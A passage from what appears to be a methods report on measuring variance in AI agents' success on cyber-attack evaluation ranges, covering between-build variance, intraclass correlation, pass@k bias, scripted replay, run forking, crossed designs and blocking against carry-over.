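Var(Y) = E[p_b(1 − p_b)] + Var(p_b)

E is the average over builds. The first term is the within-build variance, the spread among runs on the same build. It is largest when p_b is near 0.5, and it is zero if, on each build, the agent either always succeeds or always fails. The second term is the between-build variance, which measures how much p_b differs between builds.

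If μ is the average of p_b, the two terms add up to μ(1 − μ), because the first equals μ − E[p_b²] and the second equals E[p_b²] − μ². An average success rate of 0.3 therefore fixes the total variance at 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, but we can't tell from the average how much of that variance comes from the builds.

Milletarì and Kundu apply the same law to agents that attempt many tasks, and their result carries over to builds. With N runs on each of M builds, the variance of the overall success rate is

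Var(p_b)/M + E[p_b(1 − p_b)]/(MN)

Extra runs on the same builds increase N and shrink only the second term. The first term shrinks only when the evaluator adds builds.

### Two ranges with the same success rate

Suppose an agent succeeds 30% of the time overall on each of two ranges. On the first, the uniform range, its success probability is 0.3 on every build. On the second, the all-or-nothing range, it always succeeds on 30% of builds and never succeeds on the rest.

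| | Uniform range | All-or-nothing range |
|---|---|---|
| Within-build variance | 0.21 | 0 |
| Between-build variance | 0 | 0.21 |
| One run succeeds | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Two runs on one build both succeed | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Two runs on one build give one success and one failure | 0.42 | 0 |
| Two runs on one build both fail | 0.49 | 0.70 |

With one run per build, each run in either range succeeds with probability 0.3, independently of the others. The number of successes therefore follows the same binomial distribution in both ranges, and the evaluator cannot tell them apart by adding more builds.

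Ten runs on one build also fail to show the build effect, but for a different reason. On the all-or-nothing range, they give either ten successes or none. A result of 3 of 10 would rule that range out, so the evaluator learns something about the build. But the agent might always succeed or always fail on the other builds, and the evaluator can't calculate a variance from a single value of p_b.

AISI's first result for Claude Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 on "The Last Ones", does not show how much of the variation comes from the environment. If all ten runs used one build, the result does not show how other builds would differ. If each run had its own build, the result fits both imagined ranges equally well.

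Two runs on each of several builds separate the two cases. With eight builds, the uniform range produces at least one build with a success and a failure 98.7% of the time, while the all-or-nothing range never does. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) makes the same argument with coins. If someone flips each of many coins twice and gets two heads, two tails, heads then tails, and tails then heads about equally often, nearly all the coins must be fair, because any real variation among them would produce more matching pairs.

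### What retries achieve when builds differ

How much an attacker gains by retrying on the same build depends on how the variance splits between environment and model. Suppose an attacker makes five attempts on one randomly drawn build. On the uniform range, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7^5 = 0.83. On the all-or-nothing range it is 0.30, because all five attempts end the same way. An attacker who moved to a new build after each failure would have a 0.83 chance on either range.

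The general rule is

E[1 − (1 − p_b)^k] ≤ 1 − (1 − μ)^k

The left side is the true pass@k on a random build, and the right side is what an evaluator gets by putting the average success rate into the binomial formula. The inequality holds because 1 − (1 − p)^k is concave in p. It rises more slowly as p grows, so builds with above-average p_b raise the mean less than builds with below-average p_b lower it. The two sides are equal if k is 1 or if every build has the same p_b. For pass^k the inequality reverses, E[p_b^k] ≥ μ^k, because repeated success is more common when some builds are reliably easy. Ignoring differences between builds therefore overstates how often at least one of k attempts succeeds and understates how often all k succeed.

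Two runs per build are enough to estimate the between-build variance, but not to show how p_b is distributed. Suppose that on one range p_b is 0.1 on half the builds and 0.5 on the other half, while on another it is 0.2 on 80% of builds and 0.7 on the remaining 20%. Both ranges have a mean p_b of 0.3 and a between-build variance of 0.04, so with two runs per build they give the same distribution of results, however many builds are tested. Yet pass@5 is 0.69 on the first range and 0.74 on the second.

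Tian and colleagues show that, in general, data with t trials per coin can identify only the first t moments of the success probabilities, which are the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^t. Pass@k depends only on the first k moments, so k runs per build are enough to estimate it without further assumptions, provided there are enough builds. To estimate pass@k for a k larger than the number of runs per build, the evaluator has to assume a shape for the distribution of success probabilities. *Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint* (2021) describes the same limit and notes that researchers commonly assume either a few discrete values or a standard curve such as the beta distribution.

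### A worked example

An evaluator makes five runs on each of eight builds and records 16 successes in 40 runs, a success rate of 0.4.

| Build | Successes in 5 | Rate r | r(1 − r) | (r − 0.4)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
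| 8 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Sum | 16 | 3.2 | 0.80 | 1.12 |

The calculation follows the formulas that *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses for repeated runs on coding problems.

1. **Within-build variance.** The average of r(1 − r) is 0.80/8 = 0.10. This is slightly too low, because it measures each build's spread around its own observed rate instead of its true one. Multiplying by 5/4 corrects the bias and gives 0.125.
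2. **Variance of the observed rates.** The squared deviations add up to 1.12, and dividing by 7 gives 0.16.
3. **Between-build variance.** Part of that 0.16 is chance, since five runs would give varying rates even on identical builds. The chance part is 0.125/5 = 0.025, which leaves 0.135.
4. **Intraclass correlation (ICC).** This is the between-build share of the total, 0.135/(0.135 + 0.125) = 0.52.

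Counting pairs of runs gives the same between-build variance. This variance is the probability that two runs on the same build both succeed, minus the probability that two runs on different builds both succeed. Both runs succeeded in 22 of the 80 same-build pairs (0.275) and in 98 of the 700 different-build pairs (0.14), so the difference is 0.135.

The ICC also determines how much evidence the 40 runs provide about builds in general. The *design effect* is the factor by which correlation among runs inflates the variance of the estimated success rate. With m runs per build it equals

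1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here that is 1 + 4 × 0.52, or about 3.1. Dividing 40 by 3.1 gives an effective sample size of about 13, so the 40 runs are as informative about the average build as about 13 runs on separate builds. If all runs on a build always ended the same way, the effective sample size would equal the number of builds. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* makes this point about patients grouped by medical practice. More runs on the same eight builds would add little, because even an unlimited number would have an effective sample size of only 8/0.52, or about 15.

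The right standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) depends on which average the evaluator wants to know:

| Quantity | Standard error of the 0.4 |
|---|---|
| Average success probability on these eight builds | 0.056 |
| Average success probability over all builds of this kind | 0.141 |
| Pooled calculation that ignores the builds | 0.077 |

The pooled calculation, √(0.4 × 0.6/40), is too small for a claim about builds in general and too large for a claim about these eight, because it treats lasting differences between builds as chance. Zhou and colleagues found both errors when they ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. For the typical model, pooled intervals were about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed set. Choosing an interval for a rate like this one raises further problems when successes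 are rare.

Medical researchers encounter the design effect whenever they assign whole hospitals to a treatment. Billot, Copas and colleagues (2024), in *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?*, describe a trial with 22,473 patients in 38 hospitals. Staff followed the treatment guidelines for 77.3% of patients in one group and 75.3% in the other. A test that ignored the grouping of patients by hospital would have given a p-value below 0.001, apparently strong evidence of a difference, but the analysis that accounted for the grouping gave 0.56.

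The same data show how much pooling can distort pass@k. Treating all 40 runs as if they came from one build gives a pass@5 estimate of 0.94. Milletarì and Kundu recommend calculating the metric for each task first and then averaging. Applying this method to builds gives 1 for the five builds with at least one success and 0 for the other three, for an average of 0.625.

An estimate of pass@10 from these data depends on the assumed distribution of p_b. A beta distribution with the same mean and variance gives 0.69. But if the agent could never succeed on the three builds where it failed all five times, pass@10 on these eight builds could not exceed 0.625. Five failures are too few to show that the agent can never succeed on a build, since an agent with a success probability of 0.3 fails five times in a row 17% of the time.

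Zhou and colleagues tested the beta assumption on their coding problems by fitting a beta distribution to half of the problems and predicting pass@3 on the other half. Predictions from a single split missed by 6.4 percentage points on average, mostly because the two halves contained different problems. Averaging over 50 random splits reduced the error to about 1 point. This supports the beta assumption for those problems, but the test didn't go beyond the five attempts in the data. Ranges may also have more builds that an agent can never solve.

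### What each part contains

The within-build variance of 0.125 combines the model's sampling randomness with run-level environment noise. Repeating runs on the same build cannot separate the two, because both change with every run. To separate them, the evaluator has to hold one fixed while the other varies.

Even simple coding tests mix environment variance with model variance. Zhou and colleagues submitted each program to an online judge with a time limit, and 7.3% of the runs failed by exceeding it. A program that passes once can fail when resubmitted if the judge runs more slowly, so some of the apparent model variance comes from the judge.

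The between-build variance can also include effects unrelated to the builds. Suppose an evaluator makes all the runs on one build on a busy afternoon and all the runs on another at night. If the model service is slower in the afternoon, any effect on the results will look like a build effect. Mixing builds from different ranges causes a similar problem. Suppose the agent's success probability is 0.1 on every build of one range and 0.9 on every build of another. Success probability doesn't vary between builds of the same range, but pooling equal numbers of builds from the two ranges gives an ICC of 0.64. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) warns of this effect in a study that compares agent configurations, where pooling raw scores from several tasks would raise the ICC above its value on any single task.

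The build effect also depends on the agent. A misconfigured file server matters only to agents that try to go through it. On the same 99 programming problems, Zhou and colleagues measured ICCs from 0.59 for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.95 for Qwen-Turbo. An ICC measured with one model is therefore only a rough guide to the ICC for another. To find out whether a build suits one agent more than another, the evaluator must run each agent on it more than once. Otherwise a good match between agent and build looks the same as a lucky run. Hardy and colleagues had the same problem with combinations of model, scaffold and task, because their data contain few repeats.

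### ICCs measured on agents

The most extensive repeated trials that report an ICC for agents come from question answering. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) ran agents 64 times per question on two benchmarks. It used all 165 questions in the validation set of GAIA, whose questions require reasoning and tools such as web search and span three levels of difficulty. It also used a random sample of 50 questions from FRAMES, which tests whether an agent can find and combine facts from several documents.

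| GAIA level | Questions | GPT-4o success rate | GPT-4o ICC | GPT-5 success rate | GPT-5 ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 22.7% | 0.561 | 62.3% | 0.774 |
| 2 | 86 | 23.2% | 0.662 | 54.2% | 0.745 |
| 3 | 26 | 6.6% | 0.304 | 44.2% | 0.629 |

Both models could search the web. On FRAMES, the ICC ranged from 0.496 to 0.735 across eight model set-ups.

This study groups runs by question rather than by build, so an ICC of 0.7 means that 70% of the variance comes from some questions being harder than others. Questions differ on purpose, while builds of one range are meant to be alike, so these values don't show how much builds differ. Mustahsan and colleagues treat a high ICC as a sign of reliability because it means the agent tends to repeat its result on a given question. A high ICC between builds is a problem for an evaluator, however, because the result depends heavily on which builds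 the trial used.

Mustahsan and colleagues confirm that the within-group variance comes from several sources, including the model, slow or unstable outside services, rate limits, retry rules and scoring. They also counted any run longer than 120 seconds as a wrong answer, so a slow search service could make the agent look inconsistent.

An agent can have a low ICC without being erratic. Mustahsan and colleagues conclude from GPT-4o's ICC of 0.304 on Level 3 that single runs are essentially unreliable there. But the within-question variance calculated from their figures is about 0.044 on Level 3, compared with 0.061 on Level 2 and 0.078 on Level 1. GPT-4o's results on a given question varied least on Level 3, the hardest level, because it nearly always failed. The ICC was still low because success rates also differed little between questions. Billot and colleagues note that the ICC also depends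 on the overall rate in medical trials with yes-or-no outcomes. An evaluator should therefore report both variances and the success rate along with the ICC.

The study's ICC calculation also has a flaw. Mustahsan and colleagues used the variance of the observed success rates as the between-question variance, without subtracting the part due to chance (step 3 of the worked example). This makes the ICC too high when there are few trials per question. Their estimate for GPT-5 on Level 3 fell from 0.686 with two trials to 0.629 with 64, which they attribute to regression to the mean. The missing correction is enough to explain the fall, because their formula gives 0.69 for two trials when applied to the 64-trial variances. The error is negligible with 64 trials, but with two runs per build on the uniform range, where the true ICC is zero, the same formula would give about a third.

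### How uncertain an ICC from eight builds is

The estimate of 0.52 from the eight builds is very imprecise. A standard method in Mondal, Vanbelle and colleagues (2024), *Review of sample size determination methods for the intraclass correlation coefficient*, gives a 95% interval of about 0.21 to 0.84. Over that interval, the design effect ranges from 1.9 to 4.4 and the effective sample size from 22 down to 9. The interval is itself approximate, because the method assumes normally distributed outcomes and each run here is recorded as a success or a failure.

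Removing a single build can change the estimated ICC considerably. It falls to 0.39 without build 1, where the agent succeeded every time, and rises to 0.61 without build 6, where the agent succeeded three times.

The evidence that the builds differ is much stronger than the evidence about how much they differ. If the agent had the same success probability on every build, the chance of seeing rates this uneven would be only about 0.2%, according to a chi-square test. That figure is also approximate because there are so few runs per build, but the conclusion does not depend on its exact value.

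Studies with few groups in other fields have similar trouble. Marangoz (2026), in *How many athletes are enough?*, simulated fitness tests in which each athlete performs twice. With eight athletes, the estimated ICC was 0.03 to 0.05 too low on average, and about half of the simulated studies put the test in the wrong category on a scale from poor to excellent. The simulated scores were continuous, so each carried more information than a success or failure, and two runs on each of eight builds would probably do worse. *Sample size determination for external pilot cluster randomised trials* reports that pilot medical trials with grouped patients have eight groups on average. With ten groups of about 50 patients and an ICC of 0.10, such a trial might show only that a proportion lies between 30% and 70%.

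AI evaluations can produce even wider intervals. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) used data from five models to estimate a related ratio, the share of variance in safety scores that reflects lasting differences between models. The estimate was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879.

With few builds, the estimated between-build variance can even be negative. This happens when the observed rates differ less than expected by chance, and researchers usually report it as zero. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026), which studies methods for improving agents automatically, did this for 9 of 117 configurations, most of them with eight independent repetitions. A zero doesn't show that builds are interchangeable, because even if the true ICC were 0.1, a trial with five runs on each of eight builds would give a zero or negative estimate more than a quarter of the time, under the same normal assumption.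 An evaluator who then pooled the runs would understate the uncertainty, since an ICC of 0.1 with five runs per build inflates the variance by 40%.

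## Experimental layouts that isolate model, scaffold and environment

To separate model sampling from run-level environment noise, an evaluator has to hold one constant while varying the other. Reading the logs instead takes less work but is less reliable. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) had four language models read a coding agent's failed runs and mark the first mistake in each. They then restarted the agent many times from just before and just after the marked steps. At 64 of the 95 steps tested, the agent's chance of success was no lower after the step than before it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a review of 164 scholarly works and 100 practitioner records, concludes that many apparent model failures originate elsewhere in the system.

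An evaluator can instead replay a fixed attack, hold the model's output constant, fork runs partway through, or vary several factors in a planned grid. Most of the evidence on these methods comes from coding benchmarks, games and simulations, not from cyber ranges.

### Replaying a recorded attack

A scripted attacker is a program that repeats the commands from a successful run. No model takes part, so any failure comes from the environment or from a mistake in the script.

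1. Take a run that achieved full-chain success and extract its commands, including the pauses between them.
2. Find the values that change between builds, such as network addresses, session tokens and generated passwords. Make the script look these up as it goes.
3. Write a check for each milestone.
4. Run the script once on each of many fresh builds and record the first milestone it misses.
5. Run it several more times on every build where it failed. A build that fails every time probably has a lasting defect. If it fails only sometimes, the cause is run-level noise.

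Suppose the script fails on 2 of 40 builds. The estimated failure rate is 5%, with an exact 95% interval from 0.6% to 16.9%. Suppose also that the agent succeeds in 30% of runs, that any fault that stops the script would also stop the agent, and that faults occur independently of what the agent does. Without the faults, the agent would succeed in 0.30/0.95 = 31.6% of runs. Even if the fault rate were 16.9%, removing the faults would raise the agent's success rate only to 0.30/0.831 = 36.1%. Faults on this path therefore explain little of the agent's 70% failure rate.

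The conclusion applies only to the path the script takes. If the script enters through a web server, it won't detect a broken file server, although an agent that enters through the file server would fail every time. The recording also comes from a successful run, so its path probably avoids the least reliable parts of the range. An evaluator with three successful runs should turn all three into scripts, especially if they took different routes.

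A script can also exaggerate the effect of faults, since it stops where an agent might wait and try again. Without the original pauses, it could finish in minutes and miss faults that take longer to appear, such as an expired login or a full disk. By comparison, the median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra on "Zero Energy" took more than 15 hours.

Shen and colleagues used replay to rebuild the intermediate states of coding runs. They repeated the recorded commands in a fresh container and, after every step, compared the output and a fingerprint of the system's state with the original. The fingerprint included the changed files and the command's return code. They wrote 26 rules to ignore harmless differences such as timestamps and temporary file paths, but only 70 of 94 runs replayed without a mismatch because the others printed values that changed each time. They needed exact copies, so they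 discarded the runs that didn't match. Their containers had no network access, and a range with many machines would probably produce more differences. An evaluator who counted every mismatch on a range as a fault would greatly overstate the failure rate, so the procedure above checks milestones instead.

Replay uses no model tokens. The main costs are the builds, the machine time and the work of making the script portable.

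### Fixing the model's output

The opposite approach makes the model deterministic and lets the environment vary. This requires a model with open weights, which the evaluator can download and run on their own hardware. vLLM and SGLang, two common programs for serving such models, can fix the order of arithmetic, which removes the dependence on batch size that Thinking Machines identified. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* lists supported hardware, including NVIDIA cards with compute capability 8.0 or higher. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* says its version also works with non-greedy sampling. The evaluator can therefore fix the *seed*, the number from which a program generates its random draws, and keep the temperature that suits the agent rather than weaken it by using temperature 0.

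The evaluator starts two runs on the same build with the same seed, hardware and software. As long as the model receives identical text, it writes identical text. The first difference between the two transcripts must therefore appear in something the model received, either tool output or text added by the scaffold. To confirm that the set-up is deterministic, the evaluator can feed the recorded tool outputs from one run back to the model and check that it writes the same commands.

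Pairs of runs also give an estimate of the environment's contribution. Suppose an evaluator runs each of 20 seeds twice, and in 4 pairs one run succeeds and the other fails. A run with success probability p has variance p(1 − p), and two such runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). The variance within seeds is therefore half the share of pairs that disagree, or 0.10. If 30% of all runs succeed, the total variance is 0.21. About half of it then arises between runs with the same seed, where the first difference must come from the environment, and the rest comes from the choice of seed. This estimate is rough because, with only 20 pairs, the exact 95% interval for the share that disagree extends from 6% to 44%.

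A harmless difference can easily look like a fault in this layout. A new timestamp or process ID changes the model's input, which may lead the model to choose a different command. The first divergence shows where the environments began to differ, which may have little to do with why the run failed. Masking such values before the model sees them reduces the problem, but the evaluator must leave in anything the attack needs, such as a session token. A single seed is also not enough, because it tests only one line of attack, which may avoid the faults or trigger them.

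This layout is rarely possible with hosted models, because the evaluator can't control which other customers' requests share a batch with its own. The provider could use fixed-order arithmetic for everyone, but this is slower. In a test by Thinking Machines, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. The provider may also change its hardware or software, which can alter the results. The models that have completed AISI's ranges are all hosted, so an outside evaluator can seldom use this layout to test them. Tests with a weaker open model can reveal that a range is unstable, but not how much that instability affects a stronger model.

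### Forking a run partway through

To *fork* a run, the evaluator restores the machines and the agent's context to their state at a chosen step and launches several continuations. Comparing the continuations shows how much of the outcome was already settled by that step.

1. Choose a fork point that many runs reach, such as control of the first server.
2. When a run reaches it, pause between two commands. Save the disks and memory of all the machines, and save the scaffold's messages, notes and retry counters.
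3. Restore this state repeatedly and let the agent continue each time with fresh sampling and its remaining budget.
4. Repeat the process with several parent runs on the same build.
5. Compare the spread among continuations of one parent with the spread between parents.

Suppose an evaluator launches ten continuations from each of four parents and counts 8, 7, 1 and 0 successes. The calculation used earlier for builds gives a between-parent variance of 0.154 and a within-parent variance of 0.128. Events before the fork therefore account for about 55% of the variance, although four parents are too few to make this figure precise. The figure also covers only runs that reached the fork.

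This split divides the variance by when it arose, so it doesn't identify the source. The parents may differ because the model made different choices or because a service crashed in two of them. To find the source, the evaluator needs a second set of continuations in which either the model or the environment stays fixed.

In *Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents*, Admoni, Ziser and colleagues (2026) separated environment randomness from the agent's own randomness in Craftax, a survival game. At selected points they forked a trained agent into seven continuations of 20 steps each and measured the gap between the best and average scores. The mean gap was 0.455 when each continuation had its own environment randomness. It fell by about 69%, to 0.142, when all seven received the same environment draws and only the agent's choices remained random. Most of the gap therefore came from chance events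 in the game. The 69% is a reduction in this gap, not a share of variance.

The source of the spread also depended on the agent. The first action of a continuation accounted for only 3.1% of the variance in this strong agent's scores, compared with 40.5% for a weaker agent in the same game.

*Davinci-Tool* (2026), which generates training data for tool-using agents, samples several alternatives for a single decision at temperature 1, then continues each with greedy decoding. If the environment is stable, differences in the outcome come from that decision.

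Forking a run every few steps shows where it went wrong. In one coding run studied by Shen and colleagues, the agent succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations from just before step 6 and in none of 32 from just after it. Step 6 was a simple file search that led the agent to the wrong part of the code. Most failed runs (30 of 47) had no such turning point, and their chance of success fell over several steps. Estimating the chance of success throughout a run took 331 continuations on average, and simulations showed that even the full set would identify the exact step with the largest drop only 28% of the time. An evaluator with a few dozen continuations should compare two or three milestones rather than search for a single decisive command.

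The remaining budget can distort these comparisons. A late fork leaves the agent less time, so its chance of success may fall even if nothing has gone wrong. In Shen and colleagues' main experiment, 31% of continuations ran out of steps. When they gave ten of the runs a full budget at every fork, the decisive step moved more than three steps later in four of them.

An incomplete snapshot is a more serious problem. If the evaluator restores the agent's messages but not its open connections, the agent will act as if it still controls a server it can no longer reach. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) avoids such mismatches in simulated conversations by saving the complete execution state, including the effects of earlier tool calls. *Planarian* (2026) describes a system that saves an agent's local and remote state together, as a single version, between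 tool calls. A cyber range has to save the state of every machine at the same moment. The machines' clocks must also agree after a restore, because Kerberos, the usual login system on Windows networks, by default rejects requests when two machines' clocks differ by more than five minutes. A restore that leaves the clocks further apart than that could make every continuation fail.

Forking avoids repeating the early part of an attack, but saving and restoring state takes computing time. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) used forks to train coding agents, and this overhead took up about 39% of the computing time per run. Forking still beat the standard training method by 2.8 percentage points, but the advantage disappeared when forking took four times as much computing time. Snapshots of a whole network are much larger than those of a coding container, so an evaluator should time a few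 restores before committing to this layout. The same snapshots can also help estimate the chance of a rare full-chain success.

### Why a shared seed stops matching

Admoni and colleagues could give all their continuations the same environment randomness because the game draws its chance events from a random number generator. Some parts of a range work the same way, such as a program that decides at random whether a simulated employee opens a message or whether a backup job fails. Two runs with the same seed get the same sequence of random numbers, but they use those numbers for the same events only while they follow the same path.

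Suppose that in one run the fifth random number decides whether the backup job fails. In another run, the agent sends one more message, and the range uses the fifth number to decide whether the employee opens it. The backup job now gets the sixth number, and every later event also gets the next number in the sequence, even if it has nothing to do with the message.

Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, describe this problem in simulations of epidemics. Even a placebo vaccine can change who falls ill later if the program draws an extra random number to check whether the vaccine worked. They propose to calculate each random number from the seed and a label for the event:

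U_e = g(seed, event label)

On a range, an event's label might be "employee 7, third message from this sender". That event then gets the same random number in every run with the same seed, whatever the agent did before. Giving each type of event its own random number sequence is simpler, but an extra event would still shift the numbers assigned to all later events of the same type.

Matching random numbers can make comparisons more precise. If Y_1 and Y_0 are the outcomes of two scaffolds in a matched pair of runs, then

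Var(Y_1 − Y_0) = Var(Y_1) + Var(Y_0) − 2 Cov(Y_1, Y_0)

For scaffolds with success rates of 0.5 and 0.3, the outcome variances are 0.25 and 0.21, so the difference between independent runs has a variance of 0.46. If shared events produce a covariance of 0.10 between paired runs, that variance falls to 0.26, and the comparison needs 43% fewer pairs for the same precision. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) found such gains in disease models but notes that they matter less when the effect under study is large.

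Matching has limits on a real network. An event that happens in only one run has no counterpart in the other. Network delays, disk load and the order in which programs finish don't come from a seeded generator. Fixing the model's own seed has a similar weakness, because once two transcripts differ, the sampler applies the same random number to different token probabilities and may choose different tokens.

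### Crossing builds, scaffolds and temperatures

A *crossed design* tests every combination of the chosen conditions several times. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* uses a similar design on two ranges to compare seven models at varying compute budgets. To study sources of variation, an evaluator might cross six builds with two scaffolds and two temperatures and run each combination five times, for 120 runs in total.

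If every run took as long and cost as much as the median GPT-6.2 Astra run on "Zero Energy", the trial would cost about $20,000 in tokens and take almost 13 days with one run at a time on each build.

The usual analysis is a *mixed-effects logistic model*. It works with the log-odds of success, log(p/(1 − p)), so that predicted probabilities always stay between 0 and 1:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β + scaffold + temperature + scaffold × temperature + u_build + u_build×scaffold + u_day

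Scaffold and temperature are *fixed effects*, because the evaluator chose them and wants to know the effect of each. The u terms are *random effects*, because the evaluator treats the builds as a sample from a larger population and estimates how much they vary. The term u_build×scaffold captures builds that suit one scaffold better than the other, and u_day captures day-to-day variation in results.

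Suppose p is 0.3 on an average build and the standard deviation of u_build is 1. A build one standard deviation easier than average has a success probability of 0.54, and one that is one standard deviation harder has 0.14. On the log-odds scale, the variance of a single run is π²/3, or about 3.29, which is the value Hardy and colleagues use. The ICC, which is the builds' share of the total variance, is then 1/(1 + 3.29) = 0.23. The ICC of the same range would be about 0.16 if measured directly on successes and failures, as in the earlier examples. An evaluator who reports an ICC should therefore state the scale.

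Repeats are essential here too, to distinguish a bad match between build, scaffold and temperature from an unlucky run. If a combination never succeeds, its estimated log-odds drift towards minus infinity. Hardy and colleagues use a Bayesian model, in which prior assumptions pull such implausible estimates towards moderate values.

If full-chain successes are too rare, the evaluator can analyze the number of completed steps instead. Milletarì and Kundu point out that variance can be split into between-group and within-group parts for any outcome with finite variance, although their pass@k formulas need successes and failures.

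In some runs, the model may never seriously attempt the attack, perhaps because it refuses at the start. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* first measures how often runs are genuine attempts, then how much scores vary among those attempts. Selecting runs by their outcome may bias the variance estimate, so the study reports figures with and without the selection.

A scoring model that judges milestones from the logs adds another source of variation, which the evaluator can estimate by having the model score the same run several times. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, separately estimates the variation between scenarios, between repeated trials and between repeated judgements. On all nine of its measures, results varied more between trials of the same scenario than between scenarios. In the question-answering tests described earlier, by contrast, differences between questions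 usually accounted for most of the variance.

### Using a pilot to plan a better trial

Hardy and colleagues' reliability figures are based on generalizability theory. In this method, the evaluator first estimates how much variance comes from each source. In the second stage, called a *decision study*, the evaluator uses these estimates to predict how precise other designs would be before running them.

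Suppose a pilot at one temperature, analysed on the success-or-failure scale, gives a variance of 0.03 for builds, 0.02 for the interaction between build and scaffold, and 0.16 for single runs. The evaluator wants the average success rate of two particular scaffolds over all builds of this kind. With B builds, S scaffolds and R repeats of each combination, the variance of the estimate is

0.03/B + 0.02/(B·S) + 0.16/(B·S·R)

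| Design | Runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 6 builds, 2 scaffolds, 10 repeats | 120 | 0.089 |
| 6 builds, 2 scaffolds, 100 repeats | 1,200 | 0.082 |
| 20 builds, 2 scaffolds, 3 repeats | 120 | 0.058 |

Making ten times as many runs on the same six builds barely reduces the standard error, while spreading the original 120 runs over 20 builds reduces it by about a third. If the evaluator only wants to know which scaffold is better, and both face the same builds, a build that is equally hard for both doesn't affect the comparison. The interaction between scaffold and build still affects it, because some builds favour one scaffold.

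Hardy and colleagues used a decision study to plan comparisons of models across nine agent benchmarks. For the same number of tasks, they projected a reliability of about 0.75 when the tasks were spread over all nine benchmarks and 0.44 when they came from one. They also estimated that about $19,000 of balanced testing would be about as reliable as the full set, which cost more than $47,000. These projections assume that new benchmarks resemble the old ones, and projections for builds make the same assumption about new builds. A small pilot adds further uncertainty, so the evaluator should repeat the calculation with the lowest and highest plausible variances.

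### Why the shares do not simply add up

An agent that retries can hide a flaky service, as in the earlier example of a service that starts late. Suppose a trial crosses two scaffolds with a stable and a flaky version of the same login service and finds these success rates:

| Scaffold | Stable service | Flaky service |
|---|---|---|
| Retries failed logins | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Does not retry | 0.60 | 0.30 |

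Repairing the flaky service raises the success rate by 30 percentage points for the scaffold without retries and by 2 for the scaffold with them. Adding retries raises the rate by 28 points when the service is flaky and does not change it when the service is stable. Starting from the flaky service and no retries, making both changes raises the rate by 30 points, less than the 58 points obtained by adding their separate effects.

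Results from the single-source layouts therefore cannot be added together. The environment may have a large effect on a script that never retries, and that effect may disappear when an agent replaces the script. A deterministic model may show no variation on a range without faults but behave erratically on an unstable one. An evaluator who reports that "the environment accounts for 30% of the variance" should name the agent, scaffold and range on which the figure depends.

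An average over a crossed design can also hide an interaction. In the table above, the flaky service lowers the success rate by 16 points on average, but the drop is not close to 16 points for either scaffold. If the interaction is large, the evaluator should report the result for each combination.

### Run order, blocking and carry-over

Even a well-designed grid gives misleading results if the runs take place in a bad order. Suppose an evaluator tests one scaffold on Monday and the other on Tuesday, when the model service is overloaded. The second scaffold will look worse for reasons unrelated to its design.

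*Blocking* prevents this by comparing runs made under the same conditions. The evaluator runs every configuration once per day on each host (the physical computer that runs the range's virtual machines). Five days, two hosts and two scaffolds give 20 runs, with each scaffold run equally often on every day and every host. The order within each block should be random. Otherwise, a disk that fills up during the day could put the same scaffold at a disadvantage every time. If possible, builds should also move between hosts, because the effect of a slow host on a build that never moves will look like an effect of the build.

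The model must stay the same throughout the trial. Shen and colleagues used GPT-5.5 under a name that includes its release date, but GPT-6 Astra under an undated name. A company can redirect an undated name to a newer version during a trial. A dated name is safer, but the hardware or software that serves the model can still change. The evaluator should therefore record the time of every run and repeat a short reference task each day to detect changes. The scaffold's version and settings also need to stay fixed.

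*Carry-over* occurs when one run affects the next. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, describes a case from a test of Claude models on hacking challenges. One model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had made earlier. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as evidence that AI agents could exploit systems that an earlier intruder had already compromised. It also contaminates a comparison of the two models, because the second model's time and cost partly reflect the first model's work.

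The surest way to keep one run from affecting the next is to destroy the range after every run and deploy it again, but this also changes the build. An evaluator who wants several runs on one build can instead restore a clean snapshot taken before the first attack. Before each run, a program should compare the accounts, open sessions, files and scheduled jobs with the clean copy. It should check the scaffold in the same way, since a notes file left from an earlier run could contain the administrator's password.

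These checks can still miss carry-over, so the evaluator should also look at the order of the results. Suppose an agent succeeds in runs 7, 9 and 10 out of 10. If order made no difference, all 120 ways to place three successes among ten runs would be equally likely. Only two of them have run numbers that add up to 26 or more: the observed one, and runs 8, 9 and 10. The probability of a result this late is therefore 2/120, or 1.7%, which is low enough to justify inspecting the resets and the model version. With so few runs, however, the test detects only strong trends. If the successes had been runs 5, 8 and 10, the probability would have been about 9%, and a modest carry-over effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

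## How many trials to run

The number of runs a trial needs depends on the claim it is meant to support. An evaluator can see one success from a fairly capable agent in a handful of runs, but may need dozens to show that one model is better than another. To support a claim about builds in general, the evaluator also needs to test more builds, however many runs each one gets.

### Seeing at least one success

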